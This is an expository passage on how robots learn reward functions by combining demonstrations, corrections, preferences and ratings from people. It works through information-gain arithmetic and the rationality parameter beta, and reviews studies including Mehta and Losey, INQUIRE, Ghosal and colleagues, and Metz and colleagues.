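An answer with $n$ possible values can yield at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information. A choice between two paths yields at most 1 bit, and a rating from one to five stars at most 2.32 bits. If the robot can distinguish ten levels of force along each of three axes, there are 1,000 possible pushes, so a push can yield at most just under 10 bits.

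The real yield is smaller, because an answer reaches the limit only if the robot considers every option equally likely beforehand and the teacher's weights completely determine the choice. With a noisy teacher, some variation in the answers comes from mistakes, which contain no information about the weights. Many pushes also have the same effect on the features the robot knows, so the robot can't learn anything from the difference between them.

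Adding options can even make an answer less informative. Suppose again that the robot has to decide between the weights (−1, −2) and (−1, 0), which it considers equally likely:

| Question | Possible answers | Upper limit (bits) | Expected gain at β = 5 (bits) | Expected gain at β = 1 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C? | 2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Which of A, B and C is best? | 3 | 1.58 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
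| Rank A, B and C | 6 | 2.58 | 0.54 | 0.04 |

Both hypothetical teachers like B best, so they usually give the same answer when B is available. Ranking all three takes longer but also reveals their disagreement about A and C. *Beyond Labels* (2026), which studies such questions outside robotics, notes that under its model of the teacher, ranking a set of items always yields more information than picking one of them.

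### One network for demonstrations, corrections and preferences

In the cup example, the robot already has a list of features. Mehta and Losey (2022) don't use such a list in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They use demonstrations, corrections and preferences, but not scores, to train a neural network that gives each state a reward.

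A demonstration doesn't come with a worse path to compare it with, so the algorithm makes some. It bends the demonstrated path ξ at random into nearby alternatives:

$$\hat\xi = \xi + M\lambda$$

Here λ is random noise and the matrix $M$ spreads it smoothly along the path. The network then learns to score the demonstration above the alternatives, using the same pairwise loss as for video clips. A correction has to score above the piece of the path it replaced and above bent versions of itself. The chosen path in a preference only has to score above the rejected one, because both may be bad. The total loss is the sum of the losses for demonstrations, corrections and preferences.

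The algorithm trains three such networks and updates them after every input. It then finds the best path by numerical optimisation, because trial and error would be slow and possibly dangerous with a person next to the arm.

Mehta and Losey assume that a correction is better than its neighbours, which is questionable. If the teacher improves C to A, a version of A slightly closer to the table would be better still, but the loss trains the network to score it lower than A. Jain and colleagues found that robots learned much less well when an algorithm made a stronger form of this mistake and treated each edit as the best possible path.

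Mehta and Losey first tested the algorithm on 15 simulated teachers, who taught a seven-joint arm to carry a cup close to the table or around a laptop. Every version of the algorithm received six inputs. Two of each kind led to significantly lower regret than six inputs of only one or two kinds (p < 0.05). Among the versions limited to one or two kinds, those with corrections alone or with corrections and demonstrations did best. Mehta and Losey attribute this to the robot learning between corrections, whereas it received all its demonstrations before it learned anything. Timing may explain some of the differences between the versions. Six inputs also take different amounts of work depending on how many are full demonstrations and how many are choices.

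Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks. Each person used Mehta and Losey's algorithm and three others: one that imitates demonstrations, one that infers a reward from them, and one that combines them with preferences. With six inputs per algorithm, Mehta and Losey's had significantly lower regret than the last two on every task, but significantly lower regret than the imitation algorithm on only one. Participants also thought it had learned better. They didn't find it significantly easier to teach, and their ratings of how much they liked giving different kinds of feedback did not differ significantly.

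The tests with people did not compare the algorithm with versions of itself that used fewer kinds of feedback. Their results therefore support the algorithm as a whole, and the claim that three kinds are better than one or two rests on the tests with simulated teachers.

In a further simulation, Mehta and Losey compared the network with two methods that use features, coactive learning and learning from feature traces. The network did as well as these methods or worse when the robot had all the relevant features, but better on all three tasks when it had none of them (p < 0.05). Learning without features is therefore worthwhile if nobody knows beforehand what the teacher will care about.

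### Letting the robot pick the kind of question

Mehta and Losey gave the robot a fixed number of inputs of each kind, whereas in *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) the robot chooses which kind to request. It can ask for a demonstration, a correction of its proposed path, a choice between two paths, or a good-or-bad rating of a single path. It samples random paths from its current state and finds the most informative question of each kind. It then divides each question's expected information gain by the logarithm of that kind's cost and asks the question with the highest result.

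The good-or-bad question shows how hard it is to fit scores into the model. The formula treats "good" as choosing the proposed path over all the other sampled paths, and "bad" as the reverse. With the three cup paths and β = 1, a teacher would call B good only 49% of the time, although it is the best path. With β = 20, the value INQUIRE uses, the teacher would almost always call B good and almost never call A good. The model doesn't fit a person who considers A acceptable.

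Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, including a lunar lander and the arrangement of toppings on a pizza, with a simulated teacher who never made mistakes. When the method treated all questions as equally demanding for the teacher, the robot usually asked for one demonstration and then mostly for preferences. In a problem that only involved estimating eight weights and did not allow demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to preferences. Jeon and colleagues had also found demonstrations most useful at the start and comparisons most useful later, for fine-tuning.

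On average across the problems, INQUIRE learned better than robots that used only one kind of question and a robot that always started with three demonstrations. It did especially well when the robot had to ask all 20 questions from the same starting state. A second demonstration from that state is likely to look almost exactly like the first, so a fixed plan wastes questions.

When Fitzgerald and colleagues took costs into account, the robot asked more good-or-bad questions. They chose example costs: 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a preference and 5 for a good-or-bad verdict. Because their formula divides information by the logarithm of the cost, a demonstration that costs four times as much as a verdict needs only 1.86 times as much information to be chosen. This ratio depends on the unit, and doubling all four costs, as if they counted half-minutes instead of minutes,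 lowers it to 1.6. Dividing by the cost itself, as *Beyond Labels* does with costs it estimated for a word classification task, would keep the ratio at four in any unit. For robots, the measurements of effort by Koppol and colleagues would be a more realistic starting point than round numbers.

### A separate β for each kind of feedback

INQUIRE uses the same β for every kind of question, though steering an arm with seven joints is surely more error-prone than choosing between two videos. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how much this matters. In a separate calibration phase, they had the teacher give feedback for a known reward function, then estimated β as the value that made the teacher's answers most likely.

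Ghosal and colleagues simulated teachers who gave demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops in small grids of coloured cells. When these teachers made many mistakes, a robot with a fitted β learned much better than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true value. Assuming too high a β hurt learning more than assuming too low a β. They prove that if a teacher makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, which partly explains this result. If the teacher never makes mistakes, the true reward function remains a best fit whatever β the robot assumes. They therefore recommend a low estimate of β when in doubt.

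Which kind of feedback was most informative also depended on β, even when β was the same for all three. Demonstrations were most informative when the teacher was reliable, but comparisons did better when the teacher was not. An unreliable teacher who can choose from every possible path will often pick one that doesn't help to distinguish the hypotheses. A comparison limits the teacher to two options, and the robot can select both of them. So starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons, the order that had worked best for Jeon and colleagues, is not always right.

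A wrong β can make the robot ask the wrong questions and misinterpret the answers. In one test, where the teacher was very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable at comparisons (β = 10), correct values were particularly important for choosing questions. In another, where the robot overestimated every β, correct values were important for interpreting the answers.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot chose between the two kinds of feedback. But the researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by using slippery controls, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is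 on a real arm. It also didn't include scores or pushes. Fitting β for a household robot would also require its owner to agree to pursue a reward function that isn't their own.

### When the robot has heard enough

Bıyık and colleagues stop asking for comparisons once no question's expected gain exceeds its cost. The same rule works with several kinds of feedback because all the gains are measured in bits. A ratio of gain to cost only ranks the questions, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Fitzgerald and colleagues ended after 20 questions, and Mehta and Losey after six inputs.

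The rule relies on the robot's uncertainty, which shrinks too fast if the robot assumes too high a β. Suppose the robot stops asking when no question has an expected gain above 0.1 bits. It assumes β = 5, but the teacher has the weights (−1, −2) and answers with β = 1. The robot asks about A and C, the most informative pair. The teacher wrongly picks C 41% of the time, so the chance of two wrong answers in a row is 17%. After two such answers, the robot gives the wrong weights (−1, 0) a probability of 97%. No pair of paths then has an expected gain of more than 0.06 bits, so the robot stops asking. With the correct β, it would still have given the true weights a probability of 31% after the same two answers.

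More information about the weights doesn't necessarily improve the robot's behaviour. In this example, the robot carries the cup along B under both hypotheses, so it didn't need to ask any questions. The wrong hypothesis matters only when something blocks B, because the robot then picks C over A and spills the drink. When to stop asking therefore depends on the situations the robot will face later. Jain and colleagues let the teachers at the checkout decide when they were satisfied with the robot's top path. That rule needs no estimate of β, but it covers only the situations the teacher has seen.

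### Six kinds of simulated feedback

In the largest comparison, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated all the feedback rather than collecting it from people. They tested six kinds in ten environments, mostly walking robots and driving. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which give a value to a whole group of similar states) and comparisons between two such groups. For each kind, they trained a separate reward model on 10,000 pieces of feedback, and then an agent on the model's rewards.

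No kind of feedback was best everywhere, and other kinds matched comparisons or did better. Descriptions generally worked best, but they are hard to collect from people. The result for ratings contrasts with the poor results Christiano and colleagues got from exact scores. Metz and colleagues sorted the returns into ten grades, which may have made them easier to predict.

When Metz and colleagues also added noise, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons became clearly less accurate, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. Moderate noise sometimes improved the behaviour agents learned from corrections. The researchers suspect that the noise kept the model from focusing on tiny differences between similar paths.

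They combined the six kinds by averaging the predictions of the six reward models. The combination matched the best single kind in one walking environment, but in another it did only as well as the average single kind, or worse. Giving more weight to the more certain models did not reliably fix this, and preliminary tests suggested that some smaller combinations worked better than all six. So adding more kinds of feedback doesn't automatically help, even when the teacher is a program with access to the true reward.

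The simulated corrections were also very different from a physical push. A trained agent started from the same state as the learner, and its path counted as the correction if it earned a higher return than the learner's. Few people could improve a walking robot's movement this way, and collecting 10,000 such corrections from people would be impractical.

### Teachers who follow the formula

Most of the evidence for combining feedback comes from simulated teachers. If a program picks answers with the noisy choice model and the robot interprets them with the same model, a good result shows that the calculation works when the model is right, but not that the model describes people.

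Simulations are still useful, because researchers can measure regret exactly only if they know the true reward. Some simulated teachers also deviate from the robot's model. INQUIRE's simulated teacher calls a path good if its return is above a fixed threshold, which is not how the robot interprets the answer. Ghosal and colleagues simulated teachers with known human biases. Fitting β helped with teachers who were shortsighted or paid too much attention to intense moments, but not with teachers who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In all three cases, the robot often did much worse than one that knew exactly how the teacher was biased.

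Teachers can also deviate in what they want. Suppose the teacher wants the cup exactly 20 centimetres above the table, rather than as low as possible. A robot that only weighs height against tilt can't represent this. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) compared reward models with and without such target values, using simulated teachers of each type. The reward model's structure affected how often the robot asked for each kind of feedback, and the robot typically learned best when that structure matched the teacher's. Simulations that give both the same structure therefore probably make learning look easier than it is.

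The objection is most serious when a simulation ranks the interfaces, because the ranking depends on how reliable the researcher makes the teacher at each of them. Ghosal and colleagues could change which kind of feedback was most informative just by changing β. Replacing the teacher with a measuring device can also change the ranking. In the cup-and-ball experiment, choices led to a higher share of catches than stars when people gave the feedback, but a lower share when cameras did, so testing only with cameras would have given Hindemith and colleagues reason to recommend stars.
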